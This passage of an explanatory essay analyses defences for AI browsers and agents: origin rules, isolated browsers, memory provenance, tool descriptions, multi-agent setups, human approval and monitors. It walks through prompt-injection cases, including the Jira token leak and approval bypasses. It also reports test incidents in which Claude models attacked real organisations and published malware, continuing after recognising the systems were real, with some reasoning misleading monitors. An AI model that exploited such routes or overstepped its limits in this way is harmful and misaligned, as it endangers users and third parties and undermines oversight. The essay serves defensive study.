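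NCC Group's rule about the least trusted text covers this case. Strangers who comment on a help page aren't allowed to edit it, so an agent that has read their comments shouldn't be able to edit it either. Counting properties is quicker and easier to remember, but a developer still has to ask what the writer of each piece of text is allowed to do.

### What an origin rule would block

Trail of Bits proposes a rule for AI browsers that restricts individual requests. The rule is based on origins. An origin is roughly one website, identified by the protocol, host name and port in its address. The browser would keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list would determine where the assistant could send requests.

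| Origins in the chat | Requests allowed | A task that works | A task that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Opening a page that the user names | None |
| One | Only to that origin | Reading about a kettle and adding it to the same shop's basket | Checking the kettle's price at another shop |
| Several | None | Comparing two documents that the user attached | Ordering the product that the comparison favours |

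Trail of Bits would allow no requests in the last case because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

The firm's rule would block many everyday tasks, though the firm doesn't list them. Gmail and Google Calendar have different host names, so an assistant that had read an invitation in Gmail couldn't add the event to the calendar. If the user attached an invoice as a PDF, the assistant couldn't open the bank's website to pay it.

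Web search is particularly awkward because the results contain text from many sites and the search itself can carry data out of the chat. Trail of Bits would therefore permit a search only when the list of origins is empty, and would count the results as several origins. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the assistant from opening any of the pages it found, so the user would have to choose a result and start a new chat. The firm regards the rule as a long-term proposal that needs more research, so a practical version might treat search differently.

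Google's Chrome team rejects such a strict limit. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that agents have to work across websites, for example to collect ingredients from one site and fill a shopping cart on another. Chrome's design allows several origins in a task, some that the agent may only read and others where it may also click and type. Information from any permitted origin can go only to the second group. When Parker wrote, Chrome's first version tracked only that second group.

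The shopping task can work under Chrome's design, but only if something decides which sites are relevant. Chrome uses a gating function that doesn't see untrusted web content. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a variant of a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the visit fits the task. Trail of Bits' rule can be enforced by simple counting, whereas Chrome relies on judgement, which makes its design more useful but its limits less certain. Brauchler would object to a model approving another model's actions, although keeping web pages away from the critic follows his advice about separation.

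Even the stricter rule would still allow the Instagram attack, in which the hostile message and the private ones are on the same site. Trail of Bits found that an assistant with a tool for using the page could send stolen information through Instagram's own chat. The firm warns that the same kind of attack can affect any site that displays other people's text, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

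An attacker can also steer an agent within its permitted limits. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) contains draft minutes of a discussion at the web standards body, with participants speaking for themselves. One asked what would stop a shop from using an injection to push an agent towards a slightly overpriced product. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this if the price was below it. The participant added that people respond to marketing in different ways, but many users share the same agent, so a trick that works on one user's agent may work on everyone's. Another participant found this much less frightening than a shop that could read the user's email. That seems right for any one customer, but a shop could overcharge a great many customers by a small amount each.

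Filtering what the agent sees can also remove useful content. Chrome keeps its agent from seeing embedded content, such as advertisements, that comes from sites unrelated to the task. In the W3C discussion, a participant pointed out that someone planning a trip might want the agent to notice an advertisement for a cheap flight but ignore one that falsely warns of a virus.

### Isolated browsers and narrower tools

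Trail of Bits also recommends two measures that developers could adopt sooner. The first is to run the assistant's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. An injected instruction then can't make the assistant open the user's email, because the separate browser isn't logged in. The instruction also can't log the user in to an attacker's account in the main browser.

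The firm calls this effective but restrictive, since it removes much of the convenience that attracts people to AI browsers. Users can log in again inside the separate browser when a task requires it, but this is inconvenient and gives the assistant access to private data again for the rest of that task. The developer therefore needs a way to log them out afterwards.

The other measure replaces a general web tool with a small tool for each service. A Gmail tool, for example, could fetch messages but couldn't visit any other address. This gives developers fixed arguments to check, but Trail of Bits warns that a product might need dozens of tools and would work poorly with new or unusual services. A user who wants help renewing a parking permit on a small town's website probably won't find a tool for it.

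Vendors have made similar trade-offs after their products failed. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reports that the security company Zenity got Perplexity's Comet browser to act inside a user's logged-in account with 1Password, a password manager. Perplexity fixed the underlying fault, required stricter confirmation of sensitive actions, and let companies turn the agent off on chosen sites. 1Password added options to disable automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Apart from the fix, these changes all make the agent do less or ask more often. Zenity sells security for agents, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but both vendors accepted that they needed to act.

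### Memory that outlasts a session

Meta's rule relies on the assumption that a new session starts without untrusted content, which may not be true if an agent keeps memory between sessions. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page on Monday and saves a note about where to send payments. On Friday, in a new session without web access, it retrieves the note and pays an invoice. The Friday session appears to contain only the company's own data, even though whoever wrote the web page chose where the money went.

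NCC Group would not let a model that can make payments see anything derived from the web page. That would prevent the fraud, but the agent couldn't use the note for its intended purpose. A person, or ordinary code with access to an approved list of suppliers, would have to provide the account details.

Hiding the right notes requires a record of where each one came from. Brauchler recommends labelling all of an application's data with a level of trust, and a memory system could store such a label with each note. The agent would still lose access to functions whenever it recalled something from an outside source, and after months of work such notes could make up most of its memory. Developers can avoid some of this loss by saving simple facts, such as a preference for an aisle seat, as fixed values, but they can't save a summary of a long negotiation that way.

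Agents can also leave lasting traces in places that developers don't think of as memory. Trail of Bits found that some AI browsers add the pages an assistant visits to the user's browsing history, or let the assistant add them. An attacker could use prompt injection to fill the history with illegal sites. Some assistants can also read the history, so an attacker's page listed there might influence a later conversation.

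### Tools and agents from elsewhere

A gatekeeper hides a tool's output from the privileged model, but the model still has to read the tool's description to choose the tool. If another company wrote the description, an outsider's text is in the trusted context window before the agent does anything. Trail of Bits has reported that malicious MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, can use descriptions to influence a model before it calls a tool, and can also get the model to leak entire conversation histories.

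Running the tool in a container cuts it off from the rest of the computer. As *Agentic AI and Security* explains, this limits the damage if the tool's own code is insecure, but the tool can still pass an attacker's words to the model. A company could approve a few tools, write its own descriptions for them and check each update. Employees would then lose the freedom to add whatever tool a task requires, and that freedom is much of the reason for having a common standard.

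Meta suggests that each tool could come with a declaration of which of the three properties it involves. The agent's software could then allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. This would help when people carelessly combine tools whose declarations are accurate. The maker of a malicious tool could write a false declaration, so somebody else would have to check it.

Dividing work among several agents can also hide a dangerous combination of abilities. For example, a reader agent might handle strangers' emails and customer records but be unable to send anything, while a sender agent posts messages but never sees an email. Each satisfies Meta's rule on its own. But if the reader writes a paragraph for the sender to post, the pair can take in a stranger's instruction, consult private records and publish the result. A developer therefore has to apply the rule to every group of agents that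 exchange text, as a whole. The few attacks that got past separate copies of CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests exploited the same weakness.

A login doesn't determine what an agent in such a group may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. In the example, the sender's credential is genuine, but the company needs to know whether the request came from an employee or from a stranger's email.

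If the agents exchanged only fixed types of data, as Brauchler advises, the reader agent could pass on a customer number and a choice from ten approved messages. This is safer than passing on a paragraph, but agents that can't explain anything to each other lose much of the benefit of collaborating.

### When the work itself is untrusted text

A programming agent can't avoid outsiders' text as easily as a shopping assistant, which can do most of its job without reading reviews. Programming requires reading bug reports, error messages, documentation and code that other people wrote. The agent may also have access to private code and be able to run commands.

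In 2025 Zenity demonstrated the danger at the Black Hat USA security conference. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the affected products included the programming agent Cursor when connected to Jira, which software teams use to keep track of work. *Agentic AI and Security* describes how data moved in the Jira case:

1. A company automatically copied support requests from the public into Jira.
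2. An attacker submitted a request containing an injection.
3. A user asked an agent to look at the Jira tickets, and the agent read the request.
4. The agent found secret login tokens and added them to the ticket as a comment.
5. The attacker could read the comment, because the public could see it.

Each connection had an ordinary purpose. Developers need to know what customers have reported, and comments on a ticket keep customers informed. Letting the agent read tickets but not comment on them would have closed this route, though someone else would then have to post the updates. Keeping the tokens out of the agent's reach would have protected them without affecting its work on most bugs, so that seems the better first step.

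*Agentic AI and Security* recommends a list of approved sources and advises against reading public issue trackers at all. A developer who only needs a manufacturer's documentation can easily follow that advice, but a team that fixes the problems customers report can't follow it and still do its job. Meta's internal programming agent has the same limitation because its filter admits text based on who wrote it, which suits a company working on its own code better than an open-source project that accepts bug reports from anyone.

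Programming agents are also hard to restrict because they can write new programs. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of an assistant that won't read files outside a project without permission but might be tricked into writing a script that does. A check on the assistant's file-reading tool wouldn't cover the script. File and network limits have to apply to everything the agent runs, and a container can enforce such limits. But if the container holds a password file and allows general web access, the agent can still leak the passwords.

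The same guide suggests dividing a risky task into stages. Suppose a developer needs advice from Reddit about a fault in a company's messaging software. An agent with access to the code writes a list of questions, and the developer checks it. A separate agent with only web search looks for answers and saves them in a file. The developer checks that file too, then gives it to the first agent.

The web-searching agent never has the company's code, so an injection on Reddit can't make it leak the code. But under NCC Group's rule the file of answers remains untrusted, and it goes to an agent that can change the software. The only safeguard is that the developer reads the file first. That may be enough for half a page of suggestions about a familiar system, but it is weaker protection when the file is long and the developer was researching the subject because they didn't understand it.

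### When a person has to approve

Human approval is the usual answer when an agent needs all three of the powers Meta lists. People then have to pay attention to every request, even when there are many in a day. In the W3C discussion, one participant called confirmation fatigue "the single biggest problem" with keeping humans in the loop. This is one person's opinion, but Meta also lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its designs could fail.

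Showing users more text doesn't necessarily help. Trail of Bits recommends showing them the exact text that a tool will pass to the model, so that a web page can't include words that the assistant reads but the user can't see. But the firm concedes that people are unlikely to read a long document carefully and may accept it blindly, which it calls "security theater". It thinks previews work better for short text, or alongside software that flags suspicious passages.

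Approval also works only if the agent can't bypass the software that enforces it. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, Vandevanter (2025) of Trail of Bits reported that the firm had bypassed human approval protections for system commands on three agent platforms. Another participant in the W3C discussion pointed out that an agent operating the browser can click "yes" itself when a website asks its visitor to confirm something.

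People may be more careful if they are asked to confirm actions less often. NCC Group's advice to confirm write operations is manageable when an assistant makes one purchase a week, but it would exhaust someone whose agent edits files all day. Chrome requests confirmation only for certain actions, such as visiting a banking or medical site, signing in with a saved password, or completing a purchase. A W3C participant proposed asking at the start of a task instead. The user would grant access to Gmail, for example, and the agent would be logged out of everything else. The user would make one decision, while they still remember what they asked for. This approach doesn't protect the Gmail account if an injection arrives in an email.

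None of this helps an agent that works in the background. Meta acknowledges that asking a person to approve such an agent's actions may be "disruptive or ineffective" and is researching other agents that could supervise instead. Programming tools are already moving toward automated supervision. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several plans for its programming agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, classifiers block actions that appear dangerous. This avoids approval fatigue, but it replaces the human approval the consultancies wanted with the kind of guardrail they warned against relying on.

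### When there is no attacker

Meta states that its rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes. For example, its internal programming agent satisfies the rule because it reads only text from trusted authors, even though it can change production systems. Filtering what the agent reads wouldn't stop it from misunderstanding an engineer's request and deleting a database.

The wide version of Models as Threat Actors covers such a mistake, because an attacker in the model's place could do anything a confused model could. The narrow version would not cover this agent, because the agent reads no untrusted text.

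Brauchler's factory, which needs separate safety checks in case its model misses a danger, is another case for the wide version. The model could also stop the machines repeatedly for no reason. Brauchler wouldn't build an override to keep them running when the model reports danger, because ignoring a correct warning could kill someone. Instead, the factory should adjust the model until the number of false alarms is acceptable.

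NCC Group suggests physical sensors, conventional algorithms and people as independent safeguards for an oil processing plant. If only a pressure limit matters, ordinary code can monitor it and the plant doesn't need a model. A model is useful for detecting warning signs that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but the independent safeguards may not catch those signs.

Incidents in 2026 show how much an agent can do without an outside attacker. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into fictional computers and find hidden information. The instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident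 and published a longer assessment. The models had run without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

| Model | What happened | What Anthropic's later work added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real | It continued much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
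| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 real systems ran | Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| An internal research model | It entered a company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real | It carried on in most of the repeated runs |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this incident in the same depth |

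In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account of what they believed.

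Anthropic doesn't discuss NCC Group's method, but the incidents are a useful test of it. A reviewer using the wide version would have asked what an attacker in Claude's place could reach, and an open internet connection would have alarmed them. A reviewer using the narrow version would probably have left these models out, because a map would have shown no route for a stranger's text to reach them. Anthropic and its partner had supplied the instructions and the fictional setting, and they believed the environment was sealed.

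The wide version could still have missed the problem if it covered only the intended design, which had no internet connection. Finding the connection required checking the running system. In its July report, Anthropic included careful validation of every path to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Keeping hostile text away from the models would not have prevented these incidents, because the harmful instructions came from the test itself. Limiting what the models could reach would have worked, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's environments had been isolated as intended. It adds that isolation can only be one layer of protection, and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail.

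Anthropic also tested several software monitors, which can stand in for human supervision, on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Other monitors, which check a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Brauchler's objection to using one model to check another concerned text from attackers, but in this case the misleading text came from the model under supervision.

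These were unusual tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Even at the lower rate, few companies would give a model real authority without independent limits on what it could do.

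An independent limit is easiest to build when someone can define the danger in advance. A factory can measure temperature, and a test network can refuse connections to outside addresses. No sensor can detect that an agent has sent a customer the wrong contract. For that kind of work, a company has to narrow the agent's authority, check its output or give the job to someone else.

Some tasks require giving the agent a dangerous connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing the environment would have defeated their purpose. They could have used a network filter that allowed connections only to approved systems, provided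 they knew beforehand which systems the model would need.
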